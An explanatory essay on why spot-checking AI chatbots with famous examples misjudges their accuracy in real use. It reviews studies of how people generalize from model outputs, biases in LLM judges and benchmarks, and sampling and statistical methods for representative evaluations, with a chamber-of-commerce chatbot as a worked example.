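In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people didn't change their estimate. For example, they saw no reason why a right answer about a television comedy should affect a forecast about arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used mostly those pairs in the main survey. The 18,972 judgements are a good record of how people generalize, but they overstate how often people do it.

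When people did generalize, they were sometimes badly wrong. Participants who saw Llama 2 70B solve a problem about saving and consumption became more confident that it could do a simple sum, but it got the sum wrong. Others saw it correctly track which players had swapped positions in a football match, but it then failed a nearly identical problem.

Errors like these can make a better model do worse in practice. Imagine two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user tries both and correctly gives the weaker one only arithmetic. She sees the stronger one solve a hard calculus problem, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem. The weaker model gets everything right and the stronger one gets a third of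 its problems wrong, even though the weaker model isn't better on any question.

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well people's forecasts fitted what each could do. The score for one pair of questions is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers the new question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's forecast, and α is the weight on wrong answers. Confidence earns credit when the model is right, and doubt earns credit when it is wrong. The researchers averaged this over 500 random pairs and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. An α of 1 suits a user who relies on the model whenever she thinks it more likely right than wrong. An α of 99 suits one who wants to be 99 percent sure, because errors would be very costly. The table gives four of the eight models.

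| Model | Errors cheap (50% sure) | Errors costly (90% sure) | Errors very costly (99% sure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when errors had minor consequences and the worst when they had very serious ones. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence.

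The scores are weaker evidence for the ranking than this suggests. When the penalty for errors is small, the score mostly reflects how often a model is right. Someone who gave every question a 62 percent chance without thinking would produce a score of 0.57 for a model that was right 80 percent of the time. When the penalty is very large, all eight scores lie between 0.379 and 0.392, so GPT-4 came last by a very small margin.

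The scores in the last column are low, which matters more than their order. Because wrong answers carry so much weight there, each score is close to the average probability people would assign to the model being wrong on questions it does get wrong. A score of 0.38 or 0.39 means they would give the model roughly a 60 percent chance of answering those questions correctly. One brief look at a model's work did very little to help people find its weak spots, whichever model it was.

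These forecasts are BERT's estimates of what people would think, not the participants' own. The models are also old, and each participant saw only one answer before revising a forecast. The researchers did not sort their questions by fame, so the results can't show whether people trust a famous success too much.

### Hard for people, easy for a model

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people generalize from an AI system's results as they would from another person's. We usually judge other people as if each had a certain level of ability and each task a certain level of difficulty. Solving a hard problem is then strong evidence of high ability, because a weak student would rarely manage it, and failing an easy one is strong evidence of low ability. This works well enough for schoolchildren, but it misleads people when they apply it to an AI system and assume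 that what is hard for them is hard for the system.

The researchers tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured a problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82 percent correctly and did about as well on the problems people found hard as on those they found easy.

The 911 participants who forecast ChatGPT's results expected it to do worse on harder problems, giving it about a 90 percent chance of solving the easiest and 65 percent for the hardest. Participants then saw one of its answers and could revise their forecast for a different problem. A success on a problem that most people fail raised their confidence by about 13 points more than a success on one that nearly everyone solves. A failure on an easy problem lowered it more than a failure on a hard one, though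 this difference was smaller. The problem they were forecasting was always hard, so part of the effect may have arisen simply because another hard problem was more similar to it and therefore seemed more relevant.

If this explanation is right, seeing the chatbot name the president of France should barely raise the confidence of the chamber's employee, because people find that question easy. Her approval of the chatbot would need some other explanation. Famous examples that are hard for people should be more persuasive. Few of us could set out the reasoning in *Brown v. Board of Education* or name the composer of the *Enigma Variations*, and someone who could do both would probably know a lot of other things. Both are easy for a model because so many people have written about them. This extends Dreyfuss and Raux's result to famous items, which they didn't test.

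More experience with a system doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. In a second experiment, 117 participants gave each of 60 problems to either a person or an AI, and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. People solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. That would solve 72 percent overall, compared with 66 percent if the AI got every problem and about 50 percent if people did.

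At the end, participants chose who should handle a final batch of each kind. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34 percent of participants gave it every batch and 55 percent chose the best policy. When the researchers presented the same AI as an anonymous "black box", 15 percent gave it every batch and 73 percent chose the best policy. These percentages are rough, since each group had only around 60 people, but the difference fits the theory that people who think of the AI as a kind of person see it beat humans on hard problems and assume it must beat them on easy ones too.

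A related experiment suggests that general familiarity with AI doesn't help much either. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, paid people to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in decisions about money, risk and fairness. The predictions were much closer to people's own choices than to GPT-4o's, and those who had used AI more did no better. These decisions were matters of preference with no right answer, so the result applies only loosely to factual accuracy.

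The same habit can make people trust a system too little. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice on the website ParentData.org. They collected real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question, and paired them so that both answers were equally useless but one was a more understandable mistake. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where in the car to fit the seat is as useless as advice on baby food brands, but a person might have misheard the question that way.

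About 450 parents and expectant parents saw the understandable mistakes and about 450 saw the strange ones. They could then choose a link to either the chatbot or a set of parenting articles. In the first group 49 percent chose the chatbot, compared with 39 percent in the second. Only 3.3 percent of the first group and 1.3 percent of the second went on to use it, or roughly 15 people and 6 people. Parents had rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so those put off by a bizarre mistake were probably giving up a good source of advice. Someone who dismisses a chatbot because it can't count the r's in "strawberry" may be making the same error.

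### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have compared the results of organizations' own spot checks with the same systems' accuracy in use. Hyk and colleagues logged the questions astronomers chose for testing a chatbot, but did not compare the astronomers' verdicts with its later performance. Vafa and colleagues did compare forecasts with accuracy, but they chose the questions themselves.

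The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Before release, each organization would record its test questions, the system's answers and the accuracy it expected. Some months later, researchers would draw a random sample of questions from users, grade the system's answers and compare its accuracy with what the organization expected. They would also need to measure how popular the subjects in both sets of questions were, because a forecast can be too high for reasons unrelated to fame, such as vague questions from users or a change of model. A stronger version would randomly assign half the organizations to test on real users' questions instead of their own.

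Without such a study, estimating the size of the error requires combining a measured gap in accuracy with a guess about what people test. For example, *The Chronicles of RiDiC* found two gaps in GPT-5's descriptions of rivers, the larger of which was 24 points. A tester who tried only famous rivers like the Rio Grande, when her users ask only about obscure ones like the Pequonnock, would overestimate accuracy by 24 points. If she tested the same mix of rivers that her users ask about, she would avoid this error. Nobody has recorded where most testers fall between these two extremes.

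## When do famous examples give a fair or even a pessimistic picture?

Testing a system only on famous rivers gives a fair result if its users also ask only about famous rivers. The result can also be fair when the task hardly depends on what the model learned about the subject in training. A test that overstates the accuracy of two models can still show which one is better. Some testers choose items that make a system look worse than it is.

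### How often do people ask about famous subjects?

A small number of terms account for a large share of people's searches. Search Engine Land's *Surprising data* (2024) describes an analysis of nearly 332 million Google queries in which 148 search terms accounted for 15 percent of searches, and the long tail for only 3.6 percent. If people used a chatbot in the same way, a check on famous subjects would be close to representative.

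But these figures leave out much of the long tail. SparkToro, which did the analysis, had data from about 130,000 US devices over 21 months, but only for terms searched at least 100 times. A separate count for September 2024 included rarer terms, and MediaPost reported that 59 percent of the 1.05 million different terms in that count came up only once. Also, about 44 percent of searches were for brands, and someone who searches for a brand may just want to reach its website.

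A model may lack the answer even when many people ask about the same subject. *On the Value of Wikipedia as a Gateway to the Web* covers April 2019, when the most visited articles included those on the rapper Nipsey Hussle and Notre-Dame cathedral. Hussle had just been shot dead, and the cathedral caught fire that month. A model trained a year earlier would have had plenty of text about both, but none about the events that sent readers to those pages.

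Chatbot users also ask about many subjects that few people have written about. For *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) collected 7,917 names from English messages in a set of a million real chatbot conversations. The names ranged from Nigeria to Jeyam Driving School, and 52 percent had no Wikipedia page. The 15 models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, consistently hallucinated more about the names without one.

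That 52 percent is a share of names, and the share of questions could be much lower. Each name counts once, so a country that thousands of users asked about counts as much as a driving school that came up in one conversation. On the other hand, the researchers dropped names if a web search found no usable page, which probably removed some of the most obscure ones.

### Accuracy per question and per person

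Whether a check on famous people is fair can depend on whether each question or each person counts equally. Let qᵢ be the share of questions that concern person i, aᵢ the model's accuracy on those questions, and N the number of people. Then

accuracy per question = Σ qᵢ aᵢ

accuracy per person = (1/N) Σ aᵢ

Suppose a newspaper's chatbot answers questions about 1,000 local people, and ten of them are nationally famous and attract 90 percent of the questions. If the chatbot is right 95 percent of the time about the famous ten and 60 percent of the time about everyone else, its accuracy is 91.5 percent averaged over questions but only just over 60 percent averaged over people. A check on the famous ten would give 95 percent, which is 3.5 points higher than the average over questions and nearly 35 points higher than the average over people.

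The per-question figure is the right one for judging how well the chatbot serves readers, but the per-person figure matters more to the people the chatbot describes. A private person can lose a job or a tenancy over a false statement that only one reader sees. The two figures can differ just as widely in real data, as GPT-4's scores on films showed. People in the same film database that Sun and colleagues used are almost as unevenly popular as the films, with 98 percent of its 7.2 million names in the tail.

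For a public chatbot, a check on famous subjects may therefore be roughly fair per question, at least for general-knowledge questions. A company's internal tool is different because many of its subjects appear in no public text. To answer a question about last quarter's travel budget, the tool has to find the information in the company's own files, and asking it about the president of France doesn't test whether it can do that.

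Fame should hardly matter when a model summarises files on private people, such as a housing association's tenants, because the model should get its facts from the files. But staff who test the system with a celebrity's name may get a correct summary even if the system failed to open the file, because the model can fill in the details from its training. With a real tenant, the same failure could produce an invented history. This argument is based on how such systems work, not on an experiment with tenant records.

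### Tasks that hardly depend on fame

People often use AI systems for tasks other than asking for facts. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 175,274 prompts that people sent to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, in one week of February 2026. Almost a quarter were requests to edit text, and only about 10 percent were general information questions. Company-specific questions made up roughly a third of all information seeking.

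Editing depends mainly on the text in the prompt and on a skill that models get a lot of training in. Draetta and colleagues found that models are less certain about obscure names than about famous ones, but a model editing a letter can copy the names from it. Testing a system on a letter about a well-known company should therefore give a fair idea of how it edits a letter about an unknown one. Testers should still avoid famous texts such as the Gettysburg Address, which the model may summarize from memory.

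Consumer products have a different mix of tasks. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses of ChatGPT on individually managed accounts. People were more than twice as likely to have it complete a task or create something at work as outside work.

The share of information-seeking also varies between products and between samples from the same product. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real chatbot conversations, it was 34 percent for ChatGPT, 38 percent for Gemini, 43 percent for Grok and 63 percent for Perplexity, which is designed for search. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses a different collection and reports 20 percent for information-seeking and 33 percent for writing.

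These shares affect how much a badly chosen set of factual questions can distort the overall estimate. Suppose a tester gets the mix of tasks right but chooses factual questions that are too famous, and so overestimates accuracy on factual questions by 21.5 points, as in the invented example in the first section. Her overall estimate will be about 2 points too high if factual questions make up 10 percent of use, about 7 points too high if they make up 34 percent, and about 14 points too high if they make up 63 percent. The gap on factual questions may be smaller for a product that searches the web.

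This helps only a tester who includes the other tasks in her check. If she asks only famous factual questions but her colleagues mostly use the system for editing, her result estimates performance on something they rarely do. It could overstate or understate how well the system edits.

### Choosing between models

Often a deployer only needs to know which of two models is better. Write A for a model's accuracy in use and e for the error of the check, so that the check gives A + e. If model 1 is the better one, it will still come out ahead when

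A₁ − A₂ > e₂ − e₁

A check on famous examples can inflate the worse model's score more than the better model's and still rank them correctly, as long as the extra inflation is smaller than the true difference between them. Suppose two models are right 70 and 65 percent of the time in use. If the check adds 21 points to the first and 20 to the second, they score 91 and 85 percent, and the deployer picks the better model. If it adds 21 and 28, they score 91 and 93 percent, and the deployer picks the worse one.

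The condition always fails when both models get every item right. Each model's score is then too high by the difference between 100 percent and its accuracy on ordinary cases, so the worse model's score is inflated more and the two models tie.

There is good evidence that models often keep roughly the same rank even when their scores are too high. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public models' scores on the original questions from four well-known tests with their scores on paraphrases of those questions. A model that had memorized the original wording should do worse on the paraphrases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

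The method could detect contamination that changed the models' ranking. When Xiao and Cheng added models that researchers had deliberately trained on the answers to GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the worst affected of these fell 17 places on the paraphrases. In a simulation, they gave half the models an unfair advantage on half the questions, and the ranking changed noticeably only once that advantage reached about 16 points. Almost all the public models were far below that level, but one, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, had a gap of 16.4 points on GSM8K.

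Two features of the study limit what a deployer can conclude from it. The models differed widely in ability, so close rivals could have swapped places without lowering the correlation much, and most people choosing a model are comparing close rivals. The study also measured the effect of memorized test questions rather than famous subjects, and the advantage from famous subjects may vary more from one model to another.

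Research on image recognition supports the same conclusion as the contamination study. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested models on new photographs collected to match ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures. In one version of the new test, the 13 best models each lost between 0.5 and 1 point, and none moved more than one place in the ranking. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that ImageNet scores are a poor guide to absolute error rates elsewhere but a better guide to rankings, because models that do well on ImageNet also tend to do well on other image tests.

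It is less certain that models do better on famous subjects than on obscure ones. In June 2026, Giordano and Razniewski asked three models to list facts about 600 subjects. They grouped the subjects by how many statements Wikidata had about each, with fewer than 20 in the least popular group and at least 50 in the most popular. Precision again measures how accurate the lists were, and recall measures how complete they were.

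| Model | Precision, least popular | Precision, most popular | Recall, least popular | Recall, most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.7% | 79.2% | 24.2% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.2% | 63.0% | 26.4% | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.1% | 54.2% | 7.5% | 8.1% |

Testing GPT-5.4 on the most popular subjects would overestimate its precision on the least popular by only 3.5 points. For DeepSeek V3.2, the overestimate would be almost 12 points. Testing on the most popular subjects would also put DeepSeek nearly 9 points ahead of Llama 4 Scout, although the two are level on the least popular.

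GPT-5.4 has higher recall than DeepSeek on the most popular subjects and lower recall on the least popular, but the differences are only 2 or 3 points and could be due to chance. GPT-5.4's recall rises by more than 14 points as subjects become more popular, while its precision barely changes, so famous examples can overstate a model's recall while giving a nearly fair picture of its precision.

### Errors that come with fame

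Fame can itself cause errors. So much text links Barack Obama with Chicago that a model may give that city as his birthplace, although he was born in Honolulu. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in 12,293 prompts. When a model answered wrongly, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. If this changed the model's output a lot, they attributed the error to a strong association with the name.

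For Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, such errors made up 1 percent of answers about the least popular subjects and 14 percent of answers about the most popular. But the model made far fewer errors of other kinds on the most popular subjects, so its total error rate still fell from 95 percent on the least popular to 48 percent on the most popular. A check on famous subjects would therefore still have overstated the model's accuracy on obscure ones.

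Errors caused by a strong association are harder to catch than other errors because, inside the model, they look much like correct recall. When Cheang and colleagues trained a model to decline questions it had been getting wrong, it declined 82 percent of the questions that had led to other errors but only 33 percent of those that had led to association errors. A test of how often a system abstains instead of answering wrongly could therefore give a more pessimistic result on famous subjects than on obscure ones. This is an inference, because the researchers did not directly compare abstention on famous and obscure subjects.

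Famous subjects also attract conflicting accounts. Published sources give two birth dates for Mother Teresa, for example, and a tester who knows only one date may mark a defensible answer wrong. When systems search, the text they retrieve can also lead to wrong answers, as it did for some popular subjects in the 2022 tests with PopQA.

Models may also be more cautious about public figures, for example by declining questions about a politician's health or private life, but this is a guess. The nearest evidence is that GPT-5.4 returned empty lists at least twice as often for people as for any other kind of subject that Giordano and Razniewski tested. Those people came from a random draw of Wikipedia articles and most were probably not famous, so the result shows caution about people in general. If models are equally cautious about private persons, this lowers scores on both famous and ordinary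 cases and doesn't bias the check.

Strict marking could have a similar effect. A historian who has read several biographies of Abraham Lincoln will spot a wrong month that most people would miss, but she may miss a plausible error about an obscure senator. Her marks would make the gap between famous and obscure subjects look smaller than it is. This is also reasoning rather than a tested result, and testing it would require comparing people's marks with carefully checked answers for both kinds of subject.

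### Checks that make a system look worse

Many testers deliberately pick items that a system is likely to get wrong. For example, they ask how many r's are in "strawberry" or whether to walk or drive to the car wash, questions that became famous because models got them wrong. Failing either one is weak evidence of how well a system drafts a letter.

Other people test a chatbot by asking about themselves. Most people are obscure, and they judge answers about their own lives unusually strictly. The invented model from the first section is right about obscure subjects 60 percent of the time, so a test of only such questions would understate its 69.5 percent accuracy in use by 9.5 points. In the quiz app, where the model is right 87 percent of the time, the same test would understate its accuracy by 27 points. Asking only one question about oneself is an even worse test, because the result can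 only be right or wrong.

Professional test makers select hard items because questions that every model answers correctly can't distinguish between models. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and the test maker removes 60 that all models get right. The model now gets 30 of the remaining 40, or 75 percent, although the model hasn't changed. This is why most models' scores fell when Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience.

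Some tests consist entirely of hard items. GPQA Diamond, for example, contains the 198 most challenging questions from a larger science test. On the larger test, people with relevant PhDs score 65 percent and skilled non-experts with web access score 34 percent. A student who asks a chatbot to explain photosynthesis should expect much better accuracy than the model's GPQA Diamond score suggests.

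Choosing test questions because one model fails them can also distort a ranking. That model will score at or near zero on them, while an equally able rival will get some right because it makes different mistakes. Choosing the questions without looking at any of the competing models' answers avoids this.

### The direction of the error

The table gives the error to expect under each condition, with other things equal.

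| Condition | Expected error |
|---|---|
| Users mostly ask about the same famous subjects, and each question counts equally | Small |
| The same use, but each person described counts equally | Too high |
| The model answers from memory and users mostly ask about obscure subjects | Too high |
| The model edits or summarizes supplied text, and the check does too | Small |
| Two models get similar boosts from famous examples | Scores too high, order usually right |
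| The boosts differ by more than the models' true accuracies, or both models get everything right | Order unreliable |
| Famous subjects have strong false associations or unusually strict markers | Less inflated, and possibly too low |
| The tester picks trick questions, her own biography or items that models fail | Usually too low |

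## How can a deployer build a check that represents real use?

The chamber of commerce can find out how well the chatbot would serve visitors by testing it on questions people have already asked the chamber. This takes days instead of minutes, mostly because someone has to look up the right answers.

### Drawing the questions

The employee starts by writing down the decision the check has to settle, which is whether to let the chatbot answer visitors on the website. She and her colleagues agree to launch it only if it would answer no more than 10 percent of enquiries wrongly. They set this limit before seeing the results because they might otherwise be tempted to match it to the chatbot's measured error rate.

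She then needs a list of the inputs the chatbot will receive. Suppose the office got 2,400 enquiries by email last year. These are a good starting point, though people who email may have harder questions than people who use a chat window.

An organization without such records could run a pilot. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) collected 200 real prompts from eight people who used a chatbot, and removed or disguised details that might identify them. Requests for advice and questions about facts or explanations made up 93.5 percent of the prompts.

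Two hundred prompts from eight people contain less information than 200 prompts from 200 people, because one person's questions tend to resemble each other. If each person contributes m prompts, and the model's results on two prompts from the same person have a correlation of r, then n prompts are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With 25 prompts each and a correlation of 0.1, the 200 prompts are worth about 59. A pilot should therefore take a few questions from many people if it can.

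The employee uses a spreadsheet to pick 400 of the 2,400 emails at random. She removes the senders' details but keeps the names of the firms they ask about, since replacing an obscure firm with "ABC Plumbing" would remove what makes the question hard. She also keeps the senders' wording, even when it is vague. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) reports that under-specified questions limit models that handle images as well as text, and tidying the questions could hide a similar weakness in the chatbot.

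Next she sorts the 400 questions by how familiar the model is likely to be with their subjects, using a rule she fixes before seeing any of its answers. A subject with a Wikipedia article might count as famous, one with some press coverage as middling, and the rest as obscure. Suppose this gives her 40 famous, 120 middling and 240 obscure questions, the same 10/30/60 split as in the invented example from the first section. For the test, she draws 15 famous, 83 middling and 202 obscure questions.

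The colleague who writes the chatbot's instructions can use the other 100 questions to make improvements. That colleague never sees the 300 test questions, which the employee also keeps off the web and out of any chatbot service that might train on them.

### Marking the answers

The employee looks up each answer before she reads the chatbot's. She uses sources that don't depend on the model, such as the official company register or a phone call to the firm. Another chatbot may have learned the same mistake from the same text, and a page the tested chatbot cites may describe a different firm with the same name. The 202 obscure questions alone would take about 34 hours at ten minutes each.

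She counts the questions that are hard to check as unsettled and reports accuracy as a range. Dropping them would be quicker, but it would make the chatbot look better than it is. If she couldn't settle 20 of the 202 obscure answers, the range would be about 6 points wide, from the accuracy if all 20 were wrong to the accuracy if all 20 were right.

She tests the chatbot as visitors would use it, with the same instructions, search tools and model version. She counts wrong answers and abstentions separately, because a visitor who reads "I don't know" can phone the office, while one who gets a wrong name may act on it. Suppose she gets these results.

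| Subjects | Share of enquiries | Questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 10% | 15 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Middling | 30% | 83 | 66 | 11 | 6 |
| Obscure | 60% | 202 | 121 | 51 | 30 |

Weighted by each group's share of enquiries, the results suggest the chatbot would answer 69 percent of enquiries correctly and 20 percent wrongly, and abstain on 11 percent. The margin of error for wrong answers is about 4 points, so the rate is clearly above the chamber's limit of 10 percent.

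The breakdown can also help the chamber decide what to change. If the chatbot passed every question about an obscure firm to the staff, wrong answers would fall to about 5 percent of enquiries, but the chatbot would correctly answer only 33 percent of enquiries. The chamber could instead let it search the membership directory and test the new version on fresh questions.

### How many questions are enough?

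Suppose a system gets 20 out of 20 randomly drawn questions right. If its true error rate is e, the chance of that result is (1 − e)²⁰, which falls to 5 percent when e is about 14 percent. So at 95 percent confidence, the system could still be wrong about one time in seven. The same calculation for the employee's original three right answers allows an error rate of up to 63 percent. Both limits apply only to the kind of question drawn.

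To estimate an accuracy a to within a margin m at 95 percent confidence, a tester needs about

n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / m²

random questions. For an accuracy near 70 percent and a margin of 5 points, that is 323 questions. A margin of 2.5 points would take four times as many. The number hardly depends on how many enquiries the system will receive, so 323 questions would serve a national helpline as well as a chamber of commerce.

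When the tester draws a separate sample from each group, the weighted estimate has the variance

variance = Σ pₖ² aₖ(1 − aₖ) / nₖ

where pₖ and aₖ are the shares and accuracies from the first section, and nₖ is the number of questions drawn from each group. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. For a fixed total, the margin is smallest when nₖ is proportional to pₖ√(aₖ(1 − aₖ)), the group's share times its standard deviation. A group gets more questions if users ask about it often or if the system's results in it are hard to predict.

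This rule gives the 15/83/202 split when the invented accuracies are 95, 80 and 60 percent. The table compares that split with two other ways to use 300 questions.

| 300 questions | Famous / middling / obscure | Margin on overall accuracy | Margin on the gap between famous and obscure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random draw | about 30 / 90 / 180 | 5.2 points | 10.6 points |
| Equal groups, then weighted | 100 / 100 / 100 | 6.2 points | 10.5 points |
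| Best split | 15 / 83 / 202 | 4.9 points | 12.9 points |

The best split requires a rough idea of the accuracies and is only slightly more precise than a simple random draw, so a tester who would rather skip the formulas can draw 300 questions at random and lose very little precision. Equal groups make the overall estimate less precise. If the tester also forgets the weights and simply averages the three groups, the invented model appears to be 78 percent accurate, which is almost 9 points too high.

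The employee estimated the group shares from 400 emails instead of sorting all 2,400. That widens her margin only from 4.9 to 5.1 points.

These formulas are unreliable for very small samples or accuracies close to 100 percent. For right-or-wrong scores on fewer than 100 items, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the Wilson interval, which many statistics programs can calculate. If a system gets 20 out of 20 items right, the interval includes error rates up to 16 percent. This is slightly higher than the 14 percent above because the interval is two-sided.

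Small tests are even less reliable for choosing between systems. Arawjo compared eight versions of a prompt for sorting customer support messages. Picking the version that scored best on 20 random messages meant choosing one that wasn't the best 43 percent of the time. With suitable statistics, 20 messages were enough to rule out the worst version in only 3 percent of trials, but 80 messages were enough in 97 percent.

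### A check for someone with an hour

A tester can pair each famous item with an ordinary one of the same form. If she asks who founded Microsoft, she also asks who founded a firm drawn at random from the local chamber of commerce's membership list. A lawyer can ask what the court decided in *Brown v. Board of Education* and then ask the same about a case from her own files. If the forms differed, a gap between the two scores could come from one set of questions being harder. An hour is enough for about 20 pairs if the answers to the ordinary questions are already on file.

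Suppose the chatbot gets 19 of the 20 famous questions right and 12 of the 20 ordinary ones, a difference of 35 points. In 8 pairs it got only the famous question right, and in 1 pair only the ordinary one. The Bonett–Price interval, which Arawjo recommends for paired right-or-wrong results, puts the true difference between about 5 and 58 points. This estimate is very imprecise, but it is enough to show that performance on the famous questions is a poor guide to performance on the ordinary ones.

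The score of 12 out of 20 also puts accuracy on questions about member firms at roughly 60 percent, with a Wilson interval from 39 to 78 percent. This doesn't estimate accuracy in use, because the tester drew firms from a list rather than sampling visitors' questions. A small difference between the two scores would be harder to interpret, since a test with 20 pairs can easily miss a gap of 10 points.

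### When a model does the marking

Many testers use a second model, often called a judge, to mark the answers. This is cheap, but the judge may have learned even less about an obscure firm than the chatbot did. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how well several judges agreed with people about which answers were correct, using questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. A score of 1 meant perfect agreement. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 0.46 on questions it could answer itself and 0.21 on those it got wrong. When it also received a correct answer written by a person, its score on the questions it had got wrong rose to 0.67.

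A small model given good reference answers even agreed with people more closely than GPT-4o did when given references written by a model. But each expert question and its answer took about an hour to write. The chamber's employee also has to spend time finding reference answers for obscure firms. Once she has phoned to find out who owns the firm on Mill Road, she can compare two names in seconds, so a judge saves her hardly any time.

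A judge without reference answers can also hide the gap between famous and obscure subjects. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that such judges tend to accept wrong answers. For example, the gap would look smaller than it is if a judge accepted every right answer but also accepted 5 percent of wrong answers about famous subjects, 20 percent about middling ones and 40 percent about obscure ones.

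| Subjects | True accuracy | Wrong answers that the judge accepts | Accuracy according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Middling | 80% | 20% | 84% |
| Obscure | 60% | 40% | 76% |
| All, weighted by use | 69.5% | | 80% |

Even if the questions in this test were a perfect random sample, the result would still be nearly 11 points too high. The gap between famous and obscure subjects would also appear to be 19 points instead of 35.

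Reference answers can also lead a judge to reject correct answers, when the references are incomplete or the judge applies them too strictly. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI judge marked GPT-4o's answers to questions about legislation against official answers. It agreed with people on 88 percent of the answers, wrongly accepted under 1 percent and wrongly rejected almost 11 percent. As a result, it accepted only 62 percent of the answers, while people considered 72 percent correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) likewise found that a model's marks diverged substantially from people's on a qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber.

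A judge that agrees with people on most answers can still score a model inaccurately. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that the score can be too high or too low by as much as the share of answers on which the judge and people disagree. If the judge's errors favour one model and penalize another, it can rank the two wrongly even when their true scores differ by almost twice that share. With 90 percent agreement, that is a difference of nearly 20 points.

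### Combining human and automatic marks

A tester with a few human marks has an imprecise estimate, and a tester with thousands of automatic marks has a precise but possibly biased one. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. It takes the judge's average over many answers, then corrects it by the judge's average error on a smaller set that people have also marked:

accuracy = (1/N) Σ s̃ᵢ + (1/n) Σ (sⱼ − s̃ⱼ)

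Here s̃ is the judge's mark and s is the human's mark, each 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The first sum covers the N answers that only the judge marked, and the second covers the n answers that both marked.

Suppose the judge accepts 78 percent of 1,000 of the chatbot's answers. People mark another 100, drawn at random from the same enquiries, and accept 70, while the judge accepts 79 of those. The judge is 9 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 78 − 9, or 69 percent. The variance is

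variance = Var(s̃)/N + Var(s − s̃)/n

The first term is small because N is large. The second is small if the judge and the people usually agree. If the judge accepted 11 answers that people rejected and rejected 2 that people accepted, the margin of error is 7.3 points, compared with 9.0 using the 100 human marks alone.

A refinement called power tuning gives the judge's marks less weight when they are less informative. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human marks the combination is then worth:

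n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/T))

where T is the total number of answers and ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's marks and the human ones. In the example, ρ² is about 0.46, so the 100 human marks are worth about 173. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, and not using the judge at all if it is below 0.2.

Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it marks, no method of this kind can more than halve the number of human marks needed. That limit probably applies to the chamber, since a judge without access to local records is unlikely to be more accurate than the chatbot about local firms.

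The correction can still be well worth making. Arawjo built an artificial example in which an automatic judge favoured longer answers. The judge scored a plain-writing version of a program 0.08 points below the original on a 25-point scale, so it appeared to be no improvement. Correcting the scores with 15 human-marked items per version put the plain-writing version 1.43 points ahead. The human and automatic marks had agreed closely, so a tester who checked only their agreement would have trusted the judge.

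The method assumes that the human marks are right and that the tester randomly chose which answers to mark. If the chamber's employee marked only the answers she could check quickly, she would mostly measure the judge's errors on well-known subjects. In the table above, the judge's scores are less than 1 point too high for famous subjects and 16 points too high for obscure ones, so her correction would leave most of the bias. She could instead draw random answers from each familiarity group, correct each group separately and weight the results by each group's share of real use.

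She also can't keep marking items until she likes the result, or choose the next item based on what the last one showed. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of the method assume a fixed sampling plan, though some newer ones relax this. Arawjo adds that anyone who adjusts the judge's instructions should do so on separate items, and recommends at least 30 human marks for each system tested.

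### Tests drawn from real questions

Some published tests start from real use, including Vals AI's comparison of legal research tools, described earlier. *Prosa* (2026) tests models on real chats in Brazilian Portuguese and marks each response against a list of pass-or-fail criteria.

A test built from real questions doesn't represent real use if it includes only the hardest ones. *Prosa* describes an earlier test, Arena-Hard-Auto, as a set of 500 challenging prompts from the logs of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Models will probably score lower on such a test than they would on everything those people asked.

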